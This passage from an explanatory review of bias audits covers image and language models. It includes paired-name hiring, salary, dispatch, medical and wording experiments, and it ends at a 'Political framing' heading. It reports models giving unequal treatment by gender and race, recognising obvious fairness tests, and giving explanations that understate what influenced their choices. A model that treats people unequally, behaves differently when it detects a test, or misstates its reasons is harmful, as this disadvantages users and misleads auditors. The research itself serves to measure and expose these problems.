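German seems to produce a more even balance in most of these categories, but its grammar complicates the comparison. *Buchhalter*, the ordinary word for an accountant, is grammatically masculine, and *Buchhalterin* means a female accountant. The German requests included feminine titles and forms meant to cover all genders, which have no English counterpart here and may account for some of the apparent improvement. For the simplest requests in English, such as "a photo of the face of an accountant", Playground v2.5 showed about 70% men. For the German versions with the masculine title, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium both showed more than 80% men.

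The Bloomberg analysis found that image models exaggerated gender differences in the workforce, but Klassert and colleagues did not. In technical jobs, every model they tested except Playground showed a smaller share of men than German employment figures do. The two studies used different models, jobs and countries, so this does not prove that image models have improved since 2023. Klassert and colleagues also had to match their 151 occupations to broad official categories, which could hide large errors in individual jobs.

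Requests in German mostly produced a higher share of white faces. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share rose from 68% to 97%. The model may have treated a request in German as a request for someone in Germany, but the change shows how much a user's language can affect who appears. DALL-E 3 was the only model in which white faces were a minority in both languages, at 43% and 46%.

There is less evidence on the newest commercial systems. Gupta and Brown found that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men in 68.5% of pictures of five jobs, compared with 84.5% for older open models. They made only 20 pictures per job, so the figure of 35% men among its nurses has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the occupation, place or surname in the request and compared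 the results with demographic data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models they tested, and gave people lighter and more uniform skin tones.

### How an emotion changes who appears

A request that leaves identity open can still affect who appears through a word that seems unrelated to identity. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight image models, four Western and four Chinese, for a photorealistic portrait of a person, and then for one of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person. They collected 1,000 pictures for each version from each model, for a total of 56,000 faces.

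When the prompt named no emotion, some models produced mostly men and others mostly women. Women made up 3% of the faces from Proteus and 95% of those from SANA, and only two of the eight models came close to an even split. The average share of women across all eight was 42%, so an auditor who looked only at the average could have mistaken several severe skews for a mild one. The models differed less in age. In six of them, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces.

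Three models produced at least 80% white faces, while Wei and colleagues estimate that white people make up 11% of the world's population. Part of this excess disappears if Western models are compared with US and European populations instead. Young adults remain overrepresented against every reference population the researchers tried.

The audit also shows why it is not enough to count one trait at a time. If gender, race and age were unrelated in a model's pictures, the expected share of young Black women would be

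P(young) × P(female) × P(Black)

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 97.4% of the faces were young, 17.2% were female and 13.9% were Black. If these traits were independent, about 2.3% of the faces would have been young Black women. The actual share was 0.6%, or six faces instead of about 23. Wei and colleagues report the same kind of shortfall in FLUX (19 faces instead of 25) and Qwen (17 instead of 21), but those differences could easily be due to chance. Four other models produced no young Black women, but they produced hardly any Black people at all, which counting by race alone would have shown.

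Adding an emotion to the request changed the age and race of the people shown, as well as their expression. On average across the models, the share of people aged 20 to 39 fell from 80% to 40% when the request was for an angry person, and the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 54%. Disgust raised the share of white faces from 49% to 81% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26% to 2%. Happiness caused the smallest changes.

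All four negative emotions made men more common. This differs from usual human stereotypes, which link anger with men but sadness and fear with women. The models seem to have learned a cruder association between unpleasant feelings and older white men. Wei and colleagues think this association may come from how captions and faces occur together in the training data, but they did not test this.

### Where the counts can go wrong

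**Labels.** Errors in software labels affect common and rare groups differently. Let p be a group's true share, s the proportion of its members that the software recognizes, and f the proportion of other people whom it wrongly puts in the group. The measured share is

m = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the software mislabels 3% of women as men and 3% of men as women. A model that shows 95% women would then appear to show about 92%, so the errors make a large skew look slightly smaller. But if a group makes up only 1% of the pictures, and the software recognizes 90% of its members and wrongly counts 2% of everyone else as members, the group's measured share is 2.9%, almost three times its true share.

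The software that Wei and colleagues used was 97% accurate for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age in tests on real photographs, though its mistakes about age put people in neighboring age groups. The researchers combined Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people into one category because the software made too many mistakes with some of these groups and the people who checked the pictures often confused them too. This made the labels more reliable, but it left no separate counts for groups that include well over a billion people. Klassert and colleagues used the same software but reported Indian faces separately, so their figures for those faces are less certain. Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but Balestri notes that lighting and camera settings can change a person's apparent skin tone.

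**Non-binary people.** The face-analysis software in both image audits recognizes only men and women, so neither audit could count anyone else. Better software would not fully solve this, because being non-binary has no particular appearance. Stories can use pronouns or state a character's gender, but Shieh and colleagues found very few non-binary characters, and only two of the 23,800 animal stories used "they" for a single animal.

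When Wei and colleagues translated their request for a portrait from English into Chinese, the share of women in the portraits from Kolors, a Chinese model, fell from 46% to 0.3%. Neither version mentioned gender. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop. Anyone who audited Kolors only in English would have found its portraits almost evenly split between women and men.

Wording can also reveal that a request is a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open language models sentences about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and measured which pronouns the models favored. Some versions mentioned gender or were phrased as a test question. These changes shifted the pronoun probabilities by an average total variation distance of about 0.5 in most models, usually from "he" toward "they". Some of that shift is reasonable, since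 asking which "gendered pronoun" comes to mind is a different task from asking a model to continue a sentence. But the result suggests that tests that mention gender can understate a model's everyday preference for men. The animal stories avoid this problem because nothing in the request reveals its purpose.

**Bare requests.** Few people ask for a picture of "a person" or for three sentences about an unnamed pig. A parent might ask for a bedtime story about a rabbit named Rosie, and the name would largely settle the rabbit's gender. The more often users give such details, the fewer answers the model's default affects, but none of these audits measured how often they do. Extra detail does not always reduce a skew, though. The portraits of angry people show that one added adjective can make the people in a model's pictures older, whiter and more often male.

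## Changing only the name: experiments on recommendations and rankings

A paired-request experiment tests whether a model treats people differently because of who they appear to be. A researcher sends the same request twice with one detail changed, usually a name, and compares the answers. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of requests. Unlike open-request counts, paired requests show how a clue to someone's identity affects a model's answers, such as whom it picks to interview or what salary it suggests.

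### The résumé experiment

The design comes from research on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés a typically white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half a typically Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names about one for every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

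A language model's responses to a single pair of résumés that differ only in name prove very little. A model that draws its answers at random may respond differently to two identical requests. Reducing the randomness does not fully solve this. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite tests in which models set to be deterministic still varied in accuracy by up to 15% between runs. A model may also react to something peculiar to one name, so a test that uses only the name Emily cannot show how the model treats white women in general.

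### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the experiment on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). They took their method from Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022).

Gao and colleagues collected 6,006 real ads for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-coded name (one much more common among Black Americans than white Americans) and the other a white-coded name. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview. Each request contained only one candidate, so nothing in it revealed the comparison.

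Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and N the total number of pairs. The gap in percentage points is

gap = 100 × (b − c) / N

Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer cancel out. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, b was 953 and c was 443, so white-coded names had an advantage of 2.12 points. If names made no difference, the split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

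χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

By chance alone, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it is about 186. For GPT-5.4 mini, the pairs split 871 to 904, which gives a statistic of 0.6 and shows no clear preference.

The same counts show that a single pair can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black-coded names more than any other model, yet in 6% of pairs its answer was yes only for the white-named candidate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model that favored white-coded names overall, the figure was 4%. Someone who tested each model with one pair would therefore have been more likely to see Llama favor the white-named candidate.

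In the table, positive gaps favor white-coded names or men, and negative gaps favor Black-coded names or women. Parentheses mark gaps that chance could easily explain.

| Model | Released | Yes answers in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
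| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
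| GPT-5.4 mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favored Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Seven of those results remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests. The other four models showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favored women.

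Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training pushed models past neutrality and that some have since moved back toward it. OpenAI's models fit this account, as their gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to roughly zero. But only one model in the test dates from 2023, too few to represent a generation. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that two earlier résumé studies of the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed. One found racial and gender bias, and the other found neither. Size may matter as well as age. Llama 3.3 70B came out only four months after the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and showed no clear racial gap.

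The instructions were the same in both tests, but GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test. This unexplained difference is more than five times the largest gap between groups in either test, so something besides the names probably changed. The comparisons within each test could still be sound, but the exact size of a gap may depend on conditions the researchers did not control.

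### How the models compare with employers

In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted 24% of applicants, and contacted white-named applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap is almost identical. Gao and colleagues describe it as larger than the human gap, but they compare it with an adjusted human figure of 1.6 points.

Equal gaps in percentage points can still differ in proportional terms. Among the human employers, 2.1 points amounted to 9% of the contact rate for Black names. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended interviewing 91% of candidates, so its gap made white-named candidates only about 2% more likely to get an interview. But it rejected about 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of white-named ones, so rejection was roughly a quarter more common for Black names. For Llama 3.1 8B, the proportional advantage for Black-coded names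 was about 7%, close to the human gap in size but opposite in direction. The tasks also differed, because employers have a limited number of interviews to offer, while a model could recommend everyone.

The human averages also hide large differences between companies. Men and women did equally well overall because some firms favored men and others favored women.

### Different questions, opposite results

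Which group a model favors can depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, the same 120 real résumés under different names. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person and how much to pay. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and in most results they also rated women as more qualified. But five of the seven offered women less pay, though the overall difference was less than three cents on the dollar. Several of these models date from 2023, so a preference for hiring women predates the models of 2024.

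GPT-4o mini shows a similar contrast across two studies. In the test by Gao and colleagues, it answered yes more often for women than for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), it estimated a salary $899 higher, on average, for the male version of the same résumé. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

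This experiment changed more than names. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", and the models' written recommendations also differed in tone. To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where these details had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

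Hiring is a familiar test of fairness, so post-training may have pushed models toward saying yes to women. Salary estimates may instead follow the training data, where women often earn less. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly suggest that models may overcompensate when a question carries an obvious risk of bias. But none of these experiments compared base models with the assistants made from them, so this explanation for the contrast remains a guess.

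Race and gender can also interact. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned names to résumés and had a GPT model score them from 0 to 100. According to Keita and colleagues' summary of the published results, which cover about 361,000 résumés, women received higher scores and Black men lower ones. An audit of race alone can miss such a pattern, because the average racial gap would be zero if Black women gained one point and Black men lost one.

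Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, made 20 models choose between two people. In 12 scenarios the chosen person received something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in 12 others something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. Rozado showed the models each pair of documents twice, swapping the genders the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for good outcomes, or 54.1% when Rozado removed the gender label and left only the names. For bad outcomes they chose the man 51.3% of the time. This gap is much smaller than the one for good outcomes, whereas a general preference for women should have produced gaps of about the same size. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny for good outcomes and disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity label.

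### Advice about pay

Whether a test finds bias can also depend on the task. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first told four models to answer exam questions as, for example, a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. These identities hardly affected accuracy. Only five of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than the 36 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. But when the models graded a user's answers instead, they told women more often than men that their answers were right, even when those answers were wrong. Every significant gender difference was in this direction.

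The researchers then had users ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, against about 20 expected by chance. The differences were largest when the researchers combined the traits that had received the highest figures and compared them with a combination of those that had received the lowest. In 35 of 40 tests, a "male Asian expatriate" was advised to request a significantly higher salary than a "female Hispanic refugee". An audit that used only exam questions would have found almost no bias in the same models.

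These users stated their identity, so the experiment does not show what a name alone would do. Born and colleagues found lower salary targets for women when only names and pronouns indicated gender. In a separate set of 6,000 open-ended requests in which users stated their gender, suggestions averaged $2,408 higher for men.

Born and colleagues also asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 negotiable items with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men (correlation 0.71). The models' advice followed a common belief about family roles, although the requests contained no information about children or a partner.

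The wording of a request can change a suggested salary more than gender does. Geiger and colleagues compared requests from an employee with requests from an employer and found that the median suggestion differed by $7,500 to $25,000 in four OpenAI models. Some difference is reasonable, because the two sides of a negotiation want different things. But a gap between men and women measured with one of these requests may not apply to the other.

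### Police calls and pain treatment

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign emergency calls to one of five priority levels. The 15 scenarios ranged from a woman asking for directions to a hostage-taking with casualties. Each scenario had two versions that differed in one detail about a person. The researchers tested both versions in English and Mandarin and collected 19,800 answers in all.

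Identity affected a call's priority mainly when it was unclear how serious the call was. Signs of religion, such as a hijab or a turban, had the largest effects, followed by gender and then race. Gender mattered more in Mandarin and race more in English. In several scenarios, the effect went against the usual stereotype.

Most of these clues were descriptions rather than names. In the race scenarios, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. No matching version described a white man, so some of the effect could come from giving any description at all. Each call also ran 30 times with only ten different combinations of opening and closing phrases, at a setting meant to remove randomness, so the 30 answers provide less evidence than 30 independent answers would.

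In medicine, Young and Matthews looked for a well-documented disparity among human clinicians, who give minority patients in the US less pain treatment than white patients. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases, changing the patient's race and sex through a label or a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less certain, because a smaller first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model made a far larger difference. The same white male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's.

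Young and Matthews also stress the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the request stays the same. They cite a clinical AI agent that changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated requests overall, and in 17.9% of those about controlled drugs. If 18% of answers about controlled drugs change anyway, seeing 18% change when the name is changed is no evidence of bias. An auditor has to check whether the changes favor one group more often than the other.

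### Order, ties and the form of the question

The position of a name in a list can matter as much as the name itself. In the scenarios with good outcomes, Rozado found that the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, so being first helped slightly more than being a woman. Suppose the two advantages simply add up, with δ for being a woman and π for being first. The chances of choosing the woman are then

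- 0.5 + δ + π if she comes first
- 0.5 + δ − π if she comes second

With δ at 0.064 and π at 0.072, the woman's chance of being chosen is about 64% when she is listed first and 49% when she is listed second. An auditor who always listed her first would report a strong preference for women, and one who always listed her second would report almost none. Using both orders equally often cancels π, but an employer who pastes two résumés into a chatbot once doesn't get that correction. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that order significantly changed which of two résumés a model chose. They tested six question formats on four models and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste.

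In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings of four applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In the rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that order matters more than demographics.

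When the four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them as equal every time. They also gave ties every time when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties for names are not evidence that the models were fair about race, or that they hid a racial preference because the test was obvious. If an auditor forbids ties between identical applications, the model has to choose on some other basis, which may be list position.

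Models can often recognize such tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what a request was for, the models described 89% of the obvious racial comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The share fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and to zero for requests with a single application. The experiment by Gao and colleagues also showed models one candidate at a time, so its results are less likely to reflect models answering more fairly because they recognized a test.

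The two studies still seem to disagree. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, which was in both studies, favored Black-coded names by about a point. Across the five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested, the estimated gap in hiring decisions was only 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. One reason may be that a yes-or-no answer can change only when an application is close to the borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran used just 12 hiring applications, which may have included few borderline cases, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of different ads. This would fit the results on police calls, where identity mattered mainly when the facts did not settle the decision. On Vohra and Ravikiran's rating scale from 1 to 5, Black-coded names had an advantage of 0.047 points in hiring. This advantage was not statistically significant after correction, but it was in the same direction as the results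 of Gao and colleagues.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in one of their own checks. With reworded instructions, Black-coded names seemed to receive ratings about 0.4 points lower. The difference vanished when they accounted for the two groups of names having appeared on different applications.

Users cannot rely on a model's explanation to reveal what influenced its recommendation. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose among doctors with different ratings, names and positions in a list. They tended to favor names that suggested women, though patient ratings mattered far more. When explaining their choices, the models mentioned demographic details and list position much less often than the influence of those factors warranted.

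### What a name stands for

A name is only a clue to someone's identity, and it can suggest other things too. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth records that were much more common in one racial group than the other. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but which many people did not associate with Black men.

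Social class is harder to rule out, because an employer might take a name as a sign of a poor background. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callback rate for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Their result is for employers in the early 2000s, and language models may have learned different associations. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate race from the social status a name suggests.

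Models may also fail to associate a name with the group the researcher intended. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each résumé, which included affiliations as well as a name. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions only 8%. They mostly answered that they could not tell. In some comparisons between Black and white applicants, the model may therefore treat the white applicant's race as unknown.

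Clues other than names can produce different results for the same identity. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of one group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so the measured bias varied in size and direction. Keita and colleagues cite another study in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. A model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike on a standard résumé could still treat them differently when they write in their own words. Names are also a poor way to study non-binary people, since few names suggest that identity. Gerszberg and colleagues used the pronouns "they/them" and found no consistent pattern in hiring, perhaps because the models did not always treat the pronouns as a sign of gender.

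## Changing only the identity: experiments on wording, tone and framing

A model can describe two people with the same facts but in words that leave different impressions. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), Google's Gemma model summarized two English social care records that were identical except for the person's gender. It described an 84-year-old man who lived alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It described the 84-year-old woman as living alone but, "despite her limitations", independent and able to manage her own personal care. The man sounds more in need of help, but a care worker who read only one of the summaries would have no reason to question it.

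### Turning wording into numbers

These experiments use the same paired design as the tests with names, but wording has no obvious unit like dollars or interviews. The simplest approach is to count words. Researchers often compare the counts with an odds ratio:

OR = [a / (A − a)] / [b / (B − b)]

Here a is the number of times a word appears in texts about men, and A is the total number of words counted in those texts. The letters b and B are the same counts for texts about women. In an invented example, "unable" makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in summaries about men and 15 of 1,000 in summaries about women. The odds are 30/970 and 15/985, so the odds ratio is about 2. A ratio of 1 means the word is equally common in both sets of texts.

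Rare words can make the formula divide by zero, as would happen if "disabled" appeared five times for men and never for women. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, avoids this by adding 1 to each count, which here gives (6/996)/(1/1,001), or about 6. Just five uses of a word can therefore produce what looks like a large bias.

Researchers also use software to score sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), formality and complexity. These tools can be biased too. Rickman tried three sentiment tools on the original care records and rejected one because it scored the male and female versions of the same text differently. The other two hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. A newer method is to have another language model rate each answer. This captures more than word counts do, but researchers need to check the rater.

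### Summaries that somebody else will read

Rickman used a London local authority's real records of 617 older people. Meta's Llama 3 rewrote each record with the gender swapped, and Rickman discarded pairs that differed in any other obvious way. Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 3,702 summaries per gender from each model.

Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, or about 10 and 7 times per 100 summaries. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Words about physical health were 5% more common for men, and words about mental health 8% more common. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman also searched the summaries for diagnoses that were not in the original records and found only 18 in about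 1.6 million checks. The differences therefore came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing them for men.

Both sentiment tools rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative. Councils allocate care according to need, so a bleaker description could help a person get care, and the scores alone don't show that the model was biased against men. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care, and an in-person assessment might correct a misleading first impression.

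Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in these summaries, so the problem is not inevitable. However, Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content.

Changing the name can also change the wording without favoring any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés under names suggesting eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that explained how the applicant suited the job. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, and average sentiment hardly differed.

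The factual sentences were stable too, but the fourth sentence varied more. To allow for chance, Nghiem and colleagues ran every request twice with different random seeds. In the three open models, changing the name produced large shifts in the fourth sentence more often than changing the seed did. In one example, Llama 3.1 credited an applicant for chief executive with "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, but described the same applicant's experience as "staff management" when the name was a Black man's. The second phrase sounds more like something the person had already done.

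Two models then rated each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. Average scores differed between groups when the models read the résumés. Those differences almost disappeared when they read only the fourth sentence, but the same applicant's scores varied more from name to name. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the same applicant differed by two points or more in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the résumés.

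Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. It violates counterfactual fairness, the principle that a person's result should stay the same if only their group changes, and an audit of group averages would miss it. It fits the definition of bias less well, because no group is consistently worse off. Much of the instability is also ordinary randomness, since between 72% and 88% of the cases that changed sharply with a new name also changed sharply when the name stayed the same. When GPT-4o mini read the complete summaries, as a recruiter probably would, large disagreements fell to 5.9%, close to the figure for the résumés.

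### Messages for men and messages for women

Islam studied a task in which the user asks for different wording. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 each wrote 440 short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy to men or women of different ages in different US regions. Islam scored the certainty of each message as

M = (C − H) / (C + H)

where C counts words such as "will" and "must" and H counts hedges such as "might" and "could". A score of 1 means that a message contains only certainty words, and −1 means that it contains only hedges.

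Messages for men scored higher than messages for women in all three models (−0.06 against −0.19 for GPT-4o, −0.18 against −0.32 for Llama, and −0.14 against −0.26 for Mistral). Other differences were less consistent. Only Llama wrote more formally to women, and only GPT-4o used clearly more verbs suggesting control or initiative in messages for men.

The certainty gap is hard to interpret because Islam's list of hedges includes "can". A message to women in the Southwest ended "Together, we can power progress" and received the lowest possible score, although most readers would probably find it confident. Part of the gap may therefore exist only because the models wrote "we can" more often to women. Islam also did not test whether either kind of message was more persuasive. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found similar gendered patterns in a newer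 model, GPT-5 mini, across several languages. The size of these patterns did not track gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages.

### Harsher replies to men

In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when users describe their own bad behavior. They built 1,298 scenarios, such as secretly spending money that a couple had set aside for their beehives. Each had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models replied, and Gemini 3 Pro rated the replies. The table averages the results across all ten.

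| Rating of the reply | Man, conflict with partner | Woman, conflict with partner | Man, public conflict | Woman, public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning words | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Share showing empathy for the user | 12% | 21% | 17% | 21% |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Full blame on the user | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |

All ten models blamed men more than women. In conflicts with a partner, the gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. The result does not seem to depend on the rater. When GPT-5.4 rated the replies instead, 97.5% of the gaps were in the same direction. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the users' gender agreed with the original ratings in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure.

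The scenarios about partners changed two things at once, because the man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend. The models may have been reacting partly to the gender of the person harmed. The gap in blame was 26 points for invasions of privacy and only 19 for minor violence. The argument that men's aggression toward women is more dangerous on average might justify extra caution about violence, but it wouldn't justify a larger gap for invasions of privacy.

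The public conflicts are a cleaner test because they did not state the other person's gender. The gaps were smaller there but did not disappear. The models rated the conduct of men and women as about equally serious, yet used more condemning words with men.

Other tests of moral judgment show how much models differ. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average rating was 1.0 for abusing a woman and 6.1 for abusing a man. Five other models also found it more acceptable to abuse a man. But Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Bolzoni and Capraro point out that people in some experiments are also more willing to harm a man than a woman, so the models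 may have learned this tendency from human writing.

Such tests can include more than two genders. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested six families of models on 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differed only in gender and pronoun. The most accurate model was most likely to judge a sentence "fair" when its subject was one non-binary person.

### The way a user writes

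Identity can also come through in how people write. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct. GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model then answered both versions.

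For emails and job applications, requests worded in a style associated with women generally got replies that were easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's replies to these requests were also less formal for all three kinds of document. Asking the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made almost no difference. A man who writes "maybe we could" would therefore get the plainer reply too, and this affects women as a group only to the extent that they write this way more often.

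GPT-4's replies were about equally polite in both cases, although the women-associated requests were far more polite. This is evidence against the possibility that the models simply copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's replies, and usually much less. Van Koevering told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that mirroring accounted for a third or less. This is weaker evidence, because the 34% refers to variation among all the replies and does not show how much of the gap between the two versions came from copying.

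The rewriting may also have changed the task. In one example, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together", and the second reply began with a friendly offer of help before giving a draft. If the scores covered the entire reply, that opening would have made the reply look simpler even if the email was no simpler. The rewritten requests combined features that may rarely occur together. Tag questions such as "isn't it?" appeared in fewer than 1% of real requests. The effect in ordinary use could therefore be smaller.

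Earlier research found a stronger contrast between how models describe a group and how they respond to its dialect. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used matched guise probing, in which a model describes the writer of a text in either African American English or standard English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when the request mentioned race, but judged writers negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. The gap was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback.

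Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) repeated the method with numerical ratings and found more bias when a model compared the two versions directly than when it rated each alone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six newer models would continue a text in the dialect it began in. When the text began in African American English, all six still gave a higher probability to continuations in standard English. When they had to choose between two continuations, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose African American English 63% of the time.

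A preference for standard English is different from a low opinion of people who speak a dialect. The preference could arise simply because African American English is rare in the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that it accounts for 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections.

### Political framing

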